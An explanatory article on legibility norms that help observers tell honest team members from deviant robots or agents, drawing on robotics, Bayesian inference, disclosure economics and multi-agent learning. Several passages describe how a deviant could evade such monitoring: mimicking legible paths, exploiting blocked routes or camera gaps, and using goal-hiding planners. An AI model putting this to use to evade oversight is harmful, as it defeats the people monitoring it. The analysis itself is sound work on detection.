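# Legibility norms for telling honest teammates from deviants

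## What is a legibility norm?

A legibility norm is a shared requirement that team members choose actions that reveal their goals to an observer, even when a less readable action would be more efficient. Roboticists borrowed the word *legible* from handwriting to describe motion that lets a bystander tell early what a robot is about to do. Most of their work concerns cooperation, where a person who can read a robot's aim can help it or step out of its way. A team might also use the norm for protection, because if honest members act readably, an observer has reason to look more closely at a member whose behaviour stays unclear. The idea draws on robotics, automated planning, game theory and the training of language models.

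A warehouse might use a central computer to plan the routes of many robots and mark some places as out of bounds, for instance because a person is walking there. *HoLA Robots* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when an attacker takes over some of the robots in such a fleet. Each robot reports its own position, so a compromised robot can head for a forbidden area while reporting its planned position. The central computer in that study at least knows the route every robot should follow, but observers often know less.

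Suppose each robot picks its own route, and ceiling cameras show the observer every robot's true position. One robot has to fetch a box from a shelf at the far end of the hall, beside an aisle that is closed because someone is working in it. The shortest routes to the shelf and to the closed aisle are the same until the last few metres. An honest robot saving time and battery will take this route, and so will a compromised robot heading for the closed aisle. Even though the cameras work perfectly, the observer cannot tell the two robots apart until there is little time left to stop either.

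In this example, a *goal* is the outcome a robot acts to bring about, such as having collected a box or entered a closed aisle. The *observer* is the person, other agent or program that watches the behaviour and infers goals from it. An *honest teammate* pursues the team's goal. A *deviant* is a team member that secretly pursues another goal because an attacker compromised it, its training went wrong or someone planted it.

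A deviant has a rival goal to hide, which distinguishes it from a teammate that only makes mistakes. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people supervised a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes into matching holes. For half of them, the arm's planned path would have failed in three trials out of four. Even though the arm had no rival goal to hide, people tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent arm and to offer unnecessary ones to the competent arm.

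### How an observer infers a goal

An observer who sees behaviour but not goals has to reason backwards from one to the other. The usual model starts from what psychologists call the principle of rational action: people expect an agent to reach its goal efficiently, and they extend this expectation to robots. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express efficiency as a cost, such as the length of a path. They assume that an agent may take any path, but that costlier paths are exponentially less likely. The observer holds a list of possible goals, gives each a prior probability, and updates by Bayes' rule as the agent moves:

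P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is what the observer wants to know. The first term on the right asks how likely this path would be if the agent had that goal, and the model answers by counting waste:

P(path so far | goal) ∝ exp(−waste)

waste = cost so far + cheapest remaining cost to the goal − cheapest cost from start to goal

Waste is the cost that the agent would have incurred for nothing if this were its goal. A robot that has moved straight towards a shelf has wasted nothing with respect to that shelf, and a good deal with respect to a shelf behind it. Each additional unit of waste under one goal, compared with another, cuts the odds of that goal by a factor of about 2.7. (The formula is an approximation, since it counts only the cheapest way of finishing the path and not every way.)

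The model shows why efficiency is uninformative in the warehouse. Along the shared stretch, the waste is zero for both the shelf and the closed aisle. The two likelihoods are therefore equal and cancel, which leaves the observer with the prior. Watching the same stretch for longer does not change this.

### Legible and predictable behaviour

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argued that legibility and predictability are different properties and often conflict. Much of the earlier robotics literature had treated legibility as an effect of unsurprising motion. *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the robot's goal infer it quickly and confidently from the robot's actions. *Predictable* motion matches the actions that an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to how people write a diary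 in their usual handwriting, with little effort, but take more care when someone else has to read the page.

In the standard example, a robot reaches for the right-hand one of two objects that stand side by side. A straight reach takes the least effort and is therefore the most predictable, but for much of its length it would also be a nearly efficient way to reach the object on the left. A reach that first swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible. It wastes some effort for either object but far more for the one on the left, so the observer's probability shifts early to the object on the right.

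To compare paths, Dragan and colleagues score each one by the probability that the observer would assign to the true goal, averaged over the whole movement:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) makes early moments count for more. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the first instant weighs twice as much as the midpoint. The score is 1 if the path makes the goal certain from the outset and 0.5 if it leaves the observer at even odds throughout. When a robot searches for a high-scoring path, the outward swing appears without any rule about exaggeration.

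People infer the goal sooner from legible paths, though the advantage is modest. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of honest motion by a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers earned more points. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with an expected 2.5 for random guessing. The type of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

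Other viewers rated how well each path matched the one they had imagined. They found the direct path more expected for the dot and for the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One expected its hand to knock over the neighbouring object, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. This is a problem for any observer who wants to use the model, because the calculation of waste depends on a cost function, and people may not share one for an unfamiliar machine.

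The score has a further weakness. The cost of the robot's path so far is the same under every goal, so it drops out of the comparison. A path can therefore keep gaining legibility under the score as it strays further from the expected route, but human observers will at some point conclude that the robot has broken down or is doing something else altogether.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, repaired the model by adding an "unknown" entry to the observer's list, which gives the same small likelihood to every behaviour. They tested this with pictures of an honest office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail, or might have some other task. One group saw the robot take a direct path, and 28 of 31 people correctly named the coffee. The other group saw an exaggerated path that ruled out the mail, which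 the older score would count as strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was fetching neither.

The "unknown" entry also helps an observer who worries about deviants. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of this family of concepts, points out that the agent's real goal may not be on the observer's list. An observer who lists only the permitted shelves will conclude that the robot is heading for one of them, whatever it does. To catch the robot on its way to the closed aisle, the observer has to list that aisle, or at least leave room for goals that nobody thought of.

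### From legible agents to a norm

Legibility, as described so far, is a property of behaviour. Behaviour can be legible by accident, by the agent's choice, or because the team requires it, and an observer may draw different conclusions in each case.

An agent may be legible by accident. If the warehouse holds one shelf and no closed aisle nearby, the shortest route already reveals the goal. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, note that motion can also obscure a robot's intentions, intentionally or not, and they found that the observer's viewing angle affects how legible a movement seems. Sometimes no detour can make the goal clear. When three possible goals stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a swing to either side would point to a neighbour.

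An agent may also choose to be legible. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated teams of two honest agents, a leader that knew the order in which the team should collect food items and a follower that had to infer it. The leader took the most efficient actions in one condition, and in the other it took actions that distinguished its current target from the rest. The follower optimised for the task in both. No one in such a team is obliged to be legible, so if the leader went back to efficient behaviour, an observer could reasonably think it was just saving steps.

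Once a team requires legible behaviour and every member knows it, being the shortest route no longer excuses an ambiguous path, because an honest teammate would have accepted a longer, clearer one. The observer has grounds to ask why a member was unclear only when such a norm is in place. How strongly ambiguity counts against that member depends on how much more often deviants are unclear than honest teammates are. Ambiguity alone doesn't prove that a member is a deviant, since an honest robot may have met an obstacle or the camera may have been at a bad angle.

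The norm also changes how an observer should interpret exaggeration. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that people who know an agent is trying to be legible may tolerate less efficient behaviour, because they can attribute it to communication. The 27 people who gave up on both coffee and mail did not know this about the agent. With a shared norm they would, but their inference would be more complicated, because they would have to reason about an agent that is itself reasoning about them.

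For the norm to work, the team must settle which goals the observer has to be able to tell apart, from what vantage point, and how early in the movement, as well as how much efficiency members should give up to be legible. Otherwise, an honest robot can break the norm without knowing it, and a deviant can always claim that it misunderstood. The robotics research offers little guidance here. Faria and colleagues mention a planning framework, LI-POMDP, that assumes all agents act legibly, but this assumption is not a rule that an observer enforces against a possible deviant.

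### Two objections

One objection is that legibility reduces efficiency. In the reaching example, the curved path is longer. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, found a similar trade-off when they tested sequences of discrete actions in several planning problems, although some problems left more room for legibility than others. Giving up more efficiency also doesn't always make behavior more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, report that legibility rose with exaggeration up to a limit, beyond which viewers became significantly less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

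Moving legibly may lengthen one member's path but still help the team finish sooner. In the simulations by Faria and colleagues, teams with a legible leader took as few steps as teams with an efficient leader, or fewer, because the follower had to infer the leader's target. But neither agent in that task could pick up any item alone. A robot working by itself while monitored by a camera would take the longer path without benefiting from it directly.

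The other objection, that deviants can copy legible behaviour, is more serious for a norm meant to expose them. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that an observer cannot distinguish behaviour that leads to a true conclusion from behaviour that leads to a false one, so the same methods can serve deception. Chakraborti and colleagues describe hiding a goal as the inverse of the legibility problem. In *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025) trained one system to handle both, with a single setting that runs from highly ambiguous to highly legible motion. They suggest that a robot may benefit from ambiguity when it faces an adversary, but they tested the system only on simulated reaching tasks, without human observers or a deviant.

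In the warehouse, a compromised robot could follow the norm by swinging wide towards the permitted shelf, then turn into the closed aisle at the last moment. The detour would lengthen its route, and the final turn would contradict its earlier path. But a deviant whose goal lies at the permitted shelf, such as damaging the box there, could follow the honest path to the end without the extra distance or the contradictory turn.

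## How does a norm turn ambiguous behaviour into evidence?

Ambiguous behaviour is evidence of deviance only if deviants show it more often than honest teammates do. A legibility norm widens this gap by reducing how often honest teammates behave ambiguously.

In an invented example, a robot has to reach bay A by one of two corridors. The middle corridor takes 10 steps but also leads to a vault that robots must not enter. The left corridor takes 12 steps and leads away from the vault. One robot in 20 is a deviant trying to enter the vault, and deviants take the middle corridor 90% of the time. The observer sees which corridor a robot enters and has to judge how likely that robot is to be a deviant.

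Without a norm, honest robots take the middle corridor 80% of the time because it is shorter. In 2,000 trips, 100 by deviants and 1,900 by honest robots, the observer would see 90 deviants and 1,520 honest robots there. The chance that a robot in the middle corridor is a deviant is

90 ÷ (90 + 1,520) = 5.6%

Before the robot chose a corridor the chance was 5%, so the observer has learned almost nothing.

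Now the team adopts a norm that requires the left corridor, and honest robots end up in the middle one on only 5% of their trips. The observer still sees 90 deviants there, but only 95 honest robots:

90 ÷ (90 + 95) = 48.6%

The same calculation is often easier in odds. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an action for a deviant, divided by its probability for an honest teammate, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by it:

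odds of a deviant after the action = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds before are 1 to 19. Without the norm, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 19, or 5.6%. With the norm, the ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 19, or 48.6%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics article on how to model the favourableness of news, calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely under every possibility. The middle corridor is close to a neutral signal without the norm.

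The norm also makes taking the left corridor stronger evidence of honesty. Without the norm, 10 of the 390 robots seen there would be deviants, or 2.6%. With it, 10 of 1,815 would be, or 0.6%. These figures hold only if deviants don't respond to the norm. If they took the left corridor as often as honest robots do, the observer would learn nothing from which corridor a robot took.

### Why half the suspects are honest

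Of the 185 robots that the observer sees in the middle corridor under the norm, 95 are honest. Honest robots outnumber deviants 19 to 1, so the observer sees about as many of each there, even though only 5% of honest trips go that way, compared with 90% of deviant ones.

The rarer deviants are, the larger the share of suspects who are honest. If one robot in 200 were a deviant, the same likelihood ratio of 18 would raise the probability that a suspect is a deviant to only 8.3%, so about 11 out of 12 suspects would be honest. Even if one robot in 20 were a deviant, the observer would need a ratio of 361 to be 95% sure. To reach that ratio, honest robots could enter the middle corridor on no more than about one trip in 400.

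Whether the observer should stop a robot on this evidence depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the norm, stopping every robot in the middle corridor would catch 90 deviants and delay 95 honest robots, which is worthwhile if an intrusion does slightly more harm than a needless stop. Without the norm, the observer would have to delay 1,520 honest robots to catch the same 90 deviants, which is worthwhile only if an intrusion does about 17 times as much harm as a needless stop.

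A quick check is easier to justify than expulsion, particularly because robots make many trips. If an honest robot enters the middle corridor on 5% of its trips, it has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20 trips. If all honest robots behaved this way, a team that expelled each robot the first time it was seen there would soon lose most of its honest members.

Waiting for a second sighting helps if it is independent of the first, because the ratio then applies twice and suspicion rises to 94.5%. Often the sightings are not independent. For example, a robot with a worn wheel may drift into the middle corridor every day, in which case sightings after the first add little evidence.

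### When honest robots are unclear

The evidence is stronger when honest robots follow the norm more consistently. In the table, deviants always use the middle corridor 90% of the time, while the rate for honest robots varies from row to row.

| Honest trips through the middle corridor | Likelihood ratio | Honest robots seen there in 2,000 trips | Chance that a robot seen there is a deviant |
|---|---|---|---|
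| 80% | 1.1 | 1,520 | 5.6% |
| 40% | 2.3 | 760 | 10.6% |
| 20% | 4.5 | 380 | 19.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 190 | 32.1% |
| 5% | 18 | 95 | 48.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 19 | 82.6% |

An honest robot may be unable to keep the norm, for example because its route is blocked. Suppose that pallets block the left corridor on one trip in ten, and every robot then has to use the middle one. Honest robots would use the middle corridor on 14.5% of trips (all the blocked ones and 5% of the others) and deviants on 91%. The likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 6.3, and suspicion from 48.6% to 24.8%.

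The observer can correct for this by recording whether the left corridor was open. When pallets blocked it, both honest and deviant robots had to take the middle one, so the ratio is 1 and suspicion stays at 5%. When the left corridor was open, the ratio is 18 again.

Faults are harder to allow for because the observer often cannot see them. If a navigation fault sends honest robots into the middle corridor on another 5% of trips, their rate doubles to 10% and suspicion falls to 32.1%. A camera that sometimes mistakes one corridor for the other weakens the evidence in much the same way.

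The observer may also be wrong about whether honest robots follow the norm. Suppose the team has announced the norm but nobody has updated the robots' software. Honest robots still take the short route 80% of the time, but the observer assumes 5%. It will then estimate a 48.6% chance that a robot on that route is a deviant, when the real chance is 5.6%. An observer could instead make the opposite mistake and assume that honest robots are only saving steps when they are following the norm. That observer would barely suspect a robot in the middle corridor, even though nearly half of the robots there are deviants.

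*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares these two mistakes in a cooperative setting with no deviant. A robot watches a person act and tries to learn what the person wants. A *literal* person simply does the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will inform the robot.

In one example, a robot doesn't know whether people may walk on the grass, and it sees a person keep to the pavement. If grass were allowed, a literal person would walk on it half the time, but a pedagogic person would always walk on it, to show that it was allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is literal should therefore put the chance that grass is forbidden at two-thirds. A robot that assumes the person is pedagogic will be certain that it's forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was literal.

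Milli and Dragan proved that in any game where a person and a robot share the same payoff, expecting teaching from a literal person never gives a better result than the opposite mistake, taking a pedagogic person literally. A robot that assumes a literal person is the best possible observer of one, so a robot that expects teaching cannot do better with that person. By definition, pedagogic behaviour serves the robot that assumes a literal person at least as well as literal behaviour does.

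They also tested the two assumptions on data from 60 people who had moved through small grid worlds. Each grid had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. Some people earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they received the learner's points as a bonus. A robot then had to use only the moves to infer which colours were safe.

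As the proof predicted, the robot did significantly worse when it assumed literal people were teaching than when it assumed pedagogic people were literal. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot did slightly better when it assumed they were literal, though this difference was not significant. Some evidence supported the explanation that people vary in how pedagogic they are, but estimating this for each person did not improve the robot's inferences.

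Team members may also vary in how strictly they follow a norm, so an observer who assumes perfect compliance will suspect too many of them. The proof doesn't extend to deviants, because a deviant doesn't share the observer's payoff and failing to detect one may do serious harm. Still, an observer would do well to measure how often honest robots take the left corridor before treating use of the middle one as strong evidence of deviance.

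### Silence as bad news

In the grass example, the person does not walk on the grass, and the pedagogic robot reasons that they would have if it had been allowed. Economists have applied similar reasoning to sellers who keep quiet about their goods.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may say nothing or something vague such as "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same logic, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the statement, the seller does best to give the true number.

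Economists call this *unravelling*. If buyers took silence about quality to mean average quality, sellers with above-average goods would gain by disclosing it. The average quality among the silent sellers would then fall, giving the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on until only the worst had nothing to gain.

Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each piece of data about a product but cannot misreport it. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. If the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, the buyer's estimates are also right on average. Since they are never too low, they cannot be too high either, so the salesman conceals nothing that matters. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

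In the warehouse, taking the left corridor corresponds to disclosure and taking the middle one to silence. The table above shows how unravelling might proceed if honest robots are built to avoid suspicion. As the share of honest robots taking the middle corridor falls from 80% to 40% and then to 20%, suspicion of a robot there rises from 5.6% to 10.6% and then to 19.1%, which gives the remaining honest robots more reason to leave.

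However, the process may never start by itself. When most honest robots take the short route, switching to the left corridor lowers suspicion by only three percentage points, from 5.6% to 2.6%, which may not be worth two extra steps. Once nearly all of them go left, the difference in suspicion between the two routes is 48 points. Either habit can persist once it is common, and a norm can move a team from one to the other.

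Similarly, *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that unravelling can still occur when disclosure is costly, unless some sellers would do worse by paying that cost than by admitting to the worst information for free. But outcomes in which only some sellers disclose may also be possible.

### Which assumptions hold for actions

Both versions of the argument assume that nobody lies, so the seller of an empty box cannot promise 100 apples. This assumption transfers worst to robots. Grossman considers statements that buyers can check at no cost after the sale, such as the number of oranges in a box. A camera can check just as easily which corridor a robot took, but the observer wants to know the robot's goal. The corridor does not prove the goal, because a deviant can walk down the left corridor too. According to *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), unravelling breaks down when some senders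 have no message that sets them apart from all others whatever the receiver believes. Honest robots are in this position if deviants can also take the clear route.

Grossman also discusses qualities that buyers cannot check, such as how well a factory built a car. Buyers can observe breakdowns, so the seller can offer a warranty against them, and buyers will distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. Likewise, an observer who cannot check a robot's goal will at least learn whether it entered the vault. A penalty for entering works like a warranty only if the deviant, or whoever controls it, cares about the penalty, and the harm may already be done by the time the observer learns of the entry.

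The argument also assumes that disclosure requires almost no effort. In the warehouse it takes two steps, which is probably few enough for the argument to hold if the team takes suspicion seriously.

In these models, buyers also know that sellers have the information. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect verify "I have reported everything I know". *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common finding in later work, that unravelling fails when buyers are unsure how much evidence sellers have and sellers cannot prove that they lack it.

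*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows the product is poor can stay silent, and buyers will think slightly better of it than it deserves, because some silent sellers have no result. Pallets blocking the left corridor help a deviant in the same way, because they send honest robots through the middle one too. The assumption therefore holds for actions only if the observer has an independent record of which routes were open.

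The observer also has to see enough of the behaviour. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. An observer who sees only the actions a team member chooses to show should be equally cautious about the others.

Finally, sellers with good products must want buyers to know about them. Hotz and Xiao (2006) show that even when disclosure is free, a firm with a high-quality product may prefer to stay silent if better information makes competing firms cut their prices. Honest robots usually gain by showing their goal, so this assumption carries over to most teams. The norm has to provide for exceptions, such as a robot that carries valuables and should not reveal its destination to bystanders.

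Markets often fall short of these conditions. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review evidence from several industries and conclude that unravelling often does not occur in practice, so third parties are needed to measure and report quality. In a warehouse, cameras and door sensors that the robots do not control could do this job.

### How sceptical people are of silence

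The unravelling argument also requires receivers to treat silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin tested whether they do in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Participants played a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver then acted on what they had learned. The researchers also asked players about their beliefs to compare these with their actions. Some senders had bad news to hide, but none was a deviant working against a team.

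Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Senders with bad news seem to have kept quiet because they expected receivers to be lenient.

Without repeated feedback, many receivers were less sceptical of silence than they should have been. Their actions were closely related to their stated beliefs, which suggests that they misjudged what silence meant rather than simply acting carelessly.

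A human observer in the warehouse might be lenient in the same way. Suppose the observer assumes that honest robots use the middle corridor on 20% of trips, when the true figure is 5%. The observer will then put the chance that a robot seen there is a deviant at 19.1% instead of 48.6%, and may let it pass. A program that applied Bayes' rule with the right rates would not make this mistake.

Feedback may be hard to get in a real team, because an observer who lets a robot pass may never learn what it was trying to do. Inspecting a random sample of robots from both corridors would provide some feedback and show how often honest robots break the norm.

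## How does an agent compute legible behaviour?

In the corridor example, the team worked out in advance that the left corridor was the clear route and told every robot to take it. A real warehouse has too many junctions, shelves and closed aisles for anyone to write down the clear choice at each one, so the robots have to compute it themselves. Dragan and colleagues' legibility score rates whole paths, which suits an arm reaching across a table better than a fleet of robots, because wheels slip, doors close and other robots get in the way.

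### One decision at a time

Planners often describe a task with uncertain outcomes as a *Markov decision problem*, or MDP. An MDP lists the situations an agent can be in (its *states*), the actions it can take, the chance that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, so an agent can look up what to do even after an action has an unexpected result.

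To find the policy, the agent works out a value for each action:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent calculates the value of the next state by assuming that it will act as well as it can from then on. An efficient agent takes the action with the highest value.

This calculation ignores anyone who may be watching. Faria, Melo and Paiva brought in an observer with the *Policy Legible MDP*, which they introduced in *Guess what I'm doing* (2022). They start with a separate MDP for each goal that the agent might have, and solve them all. They then replace the agent's usual reward with a new one:

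legible reward = exp(β × value for the agent's own goal) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all goals

An action gets a high legible reward if it is much better for the agent's own goal than for the other goals. The parameter β sets how strongly a given difference in value affects the observer's beliefs about the agent's goal.

Suppose a robot bound for bay A reaches the junction of the two corridors, and the observer wants to know whether it is going to the bay or the vault. Each step subtracts one point and γ is 1, so the value of an action is minus the number of steps to the goal. The distances to the bay are the same as before, and those to the vault are invented for this calculation.

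| Robot's goal | Through the middle corridor | Through the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Bay A | 10 steps | 12 steps |
| Vault | 10 steps | 16 steps |

With β = 0.5, the legible rewards for a robot going to the bay are

middle corridor: e⁻⁵ ÷ (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁵) = 0.50

left corridor: e⁻⁶ ÷ (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88

An efficient robot would take the middle corridor. A robot choosing by the legible reward at this junction would go left, even though no rule names the left corridor. A full solution also adds up the rewards from later steps. The size of the advantage depends on β. At β = 0.1 the left corridor earns only 0.60, because an observer who expects robots to wander learns little from a difference of four steps.

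The legible reward is flawed because it doesn't penalise long detours. For each action, the formula only compares the goals with one another. Suppose the robot in the example could also go round by the loading dock, which takes 30 steps to the bay and 40 to the vault. This action would earn 0.99, more than either corridor. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that it is hard to guarantee that an agent trained this way will reach its goal.

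In return, the method takes little computation, because the legible reward depends only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't have to track what the observer has concluded from earlier moves. According to Faria and colleagues, the method finds solutions faster than competing approaches and produces equally legible behaviour.

### Training a legible member of a team

In a team, the best action for one agent depends on what the others do. Faria and colleagues wanted agents that act independently, without a central program that sees everything they see and controls them all, so they let the agents learn together and then act separately. During training, each agent has access to the others' actions and learns its own action values with a neural network. The sum of these values is used as the value of the team's joint action.

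Training has two stages. In the first, all the agents learn the joint policy that completes the task most efficiently. In the second, some agents keep that policy while the rest train on the legible reward, so the legible agents learn to be clear while working with efficient teammates. If the number of legible agents changes, the efficient policy can be reused and only the second stage repeated.

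A legibility norm would apply to every honest member, but in these experiments only the leader, which knew the order of the targets, was ever legible. The follower used Bayes' rule to infer the next target from the leader's moves. For comparison, the researchers ran the same tasks with an efficient leader.

### Foraging and pursuit

In the foraging task, the two agents had to collect six food items on a square grid. They could pick up an item only by working together, so a follower that guessed wrongly delayed the team. The researchers drew the six positions from a set of eight, chosen so that some items stood alone and others were in clusters, where targets are harder to tell apart. They ran 250 simulations per condition on each of seven grid sizes, with the same starting positions for both kinds of leader. They discarded seven starting set-ups because a software error had stopped the agents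 from picking up food.

In the pursuit task, two hunters had to surround seven prey one after another, in an order only the leader knew. Each prey kept as far from the hunters as it could. The researchers ran 200 simulations per condition on each of three grid sizes.

| Task and grid | Did the team finish sooner with a legible leader? | Did the follower infer the target sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5×5 | No clear difference (38 steps against 39) | Uncertain (p = 0.08) |
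| Foraging, 6×6 and 7×7 | Yes | Yes, by half a step to one step per item |
| Foraging, 8×8 | No clear difference (54 steps against 55) | Yes, by half a step to one step per item |
| Foraging, 10×10, 15×15 and 20×20 | Yes | Yes, by about 8 to 17 steps per item |
| Pursuit, 10×10 | Yes (about 90 steps against 113) | Yes, by about 1 to 2.5 steps per prey |
| Pursuit, 15×15 | No difference (about 135 steps each) | Yes, by about 1 to 2.5 steps per prey |
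| Pursuit, 20×20 | No difference (about 315 steps each) | No difference (about 41 steps each) |

The follower's advantage in foraging misses the usual threshold of p < 0.05 on the smallest grid, although Faria and colleagues describe it as significant on every grid. The follower gained more on larger grids, which they attribute to the extra room to choose a distinctive route.

In pursuit, the advantage shrank as the grid grew. The researchers suggest that prey on a large grid have more time to bunch together while a legible leader is signalling, whereas an efficient leader goes straight for the capture. They propose that a leader switch to efficient behaviour when clusters begin to form. The prey in these simulations did not infer the hunters' goals or coordinate with each other, so the experiment can't show how much a team would lose to opponents that read and exploit its legible behaviour.

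For a team worried about deviants, the follower's inference matters more than the finishing time. Faster inference does not always make the team finish faster. On the 8×8 foraging grid and the 15×15 pursuit grid, the follower recognised the target sooner but the team finished no sooner.

Even so, faster inference in these experiments is a gain in coordination, not in detection, because neither task included a deviant. The prey were open opponents that both hunters wanted to catch. The follower had to work out which of the team's targets came next, but never whether the leader was pursuing one of them. To measure detection, researchers would have to replace some leaders with deviants, then count how many deviants the follower caught and how many honest leaders it wrongly suspected.

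### When every agent is supposed to be legible

Liu and colleagues come closer to a norm, because their method rewards every agent in the team for being legible. They call their model of the task a *Legible Interactive POMDP*, or LI-POMDP. A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state, and *interactive* means that each agent also models the others. An agent keeps one estimate of its teammates' goals and another of what those teammates believe about its own goal. During training it earns a bonus whenever an action moves their belief towards the truth:

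reward = task reward + w × (gap before the action − gap after it)

The gap measures how far the teammates' belief is from certainty about the agent's true goal, and the weight w sets how much legibility counts. If several teammates are watching, the agent averages over them and can give more weight to those whose understanding matters most.

Rewarding an agent for the change in its teammates' belief also removes an incentive to delay. If every clear step earned a fixed bonus, the agent could walk in circles to collect more. With a reward for the change in belief, the gain from becoming clearer and the loss from becoming less clear cancel when the agent returns to where it began, provided that its teammates believe the same thing each time they see it there. This may not hold if a teammate remembers the agent's earlier moves.

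The researchers tested the method in a maze with four exits. A leader knew which exit was the target, and a follower had to work it out so that both could reach it together. With w at 0.01, the pair scored an average of 0.89, against 0.54 for the best of the other learning methods. With w at 0.1, their performance dropped sharply, which the researchers attribute to the leader putting too much effort into expressing its goal.

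The follower's inference nevertheless kept improving as w rose. Without the bonus, the follower identified the right exit in less than 70% of games and needed nearly half the journey to do it. With larger values of w, its accuracy approached 100% and the time it needed fell by almost half. A team that wants to finish quickly would therefore choose a smaller w than a team that wants its members to be easy to read. A norm meant for detection might have to set w higher than the members would choose for the task alone.

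It is harder to say how much of the pair's higher score came from legibility. With another learning algorithm, SARSA, the success rate was 20% with the bonus and 15% when the researchers removed only the bonus. In a second environment, three agents had to reach one of six landmarks, and the new method again scored best. But most of the competing methods there couldn't recognise goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of legible behaviour.

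Faria and colleagues decided against LI-POMDP partly because it assumes that every agent acts legibly. Liu and colleagues define the team as collaborative agents, each with its own part of a common goal, and none of their tests included a deviant. If the team is honest, these assumptions let each member accept the others' behaviour as genuine.

Methods for computing legible behaviour that assume everyone is honest would protect a team poorly against a deviant. An observer who is sure that everyone is honest starts with zero odds that a teammate is a deviant, and multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 18 still gives zero. The observer will only revise its view of which permitted goal the teammate is pursuing.

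After each game in the maze, the follower found out which exit had been the target and used this to improve its later guesses. A deviant would also disrupt this learning, because it would not report its real goal and the follower would learn from false answers or none. In the environment with three agents, the second agent saw only the first, and the third saw only the second. If the second were a deviant, the third could follow it to the wrong landmark without ever seeing the agent that knew the right one.

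A team could keep the bonus, so that each member still learns to be legible, but drop the assumption. Observers would then give some prior probability to forbidden goals and check a member's real goal in some other way. None of the experiments tested this.

### Deciding how much to show

A robot that computes legible behaviour needs a model of what the observer can see. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends observer-aware planning to observers who see only part of what happens. The agent knows the full state and what the observer sees, so it can track the observer's belief and choose actions that make that belief more accurate. In a warehouse with gaps between the cameras, an honest robot could use such a method to pick a route that passes a camera early.

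A deviant could use the same knowledge to find where nobody is looking. Lepers and colleagues note that earlier work on such planning also covers agents that hide their goals, but their own model has a single agent and a passive observer, so it does not cover deviants within a team. Their framework also allows the agent's goal to change on the way, and a norm would have to allow for this if robots receive new orders while moving.

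Shi and colleagues built a system that lets teams adjust how legible a robot's movements are. Its setting ranges from −1 for the most ambiguous path, through 0 for the predictable one, to 1 for the most legible. To create training data, the researchers generated many curved paths to each target. For every point on a path, they estimated the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal from position alone, and they gave early points more weight. They then ranked the paths and trained one model to draw a path for a requested rank and another to turn that path into robot actions.

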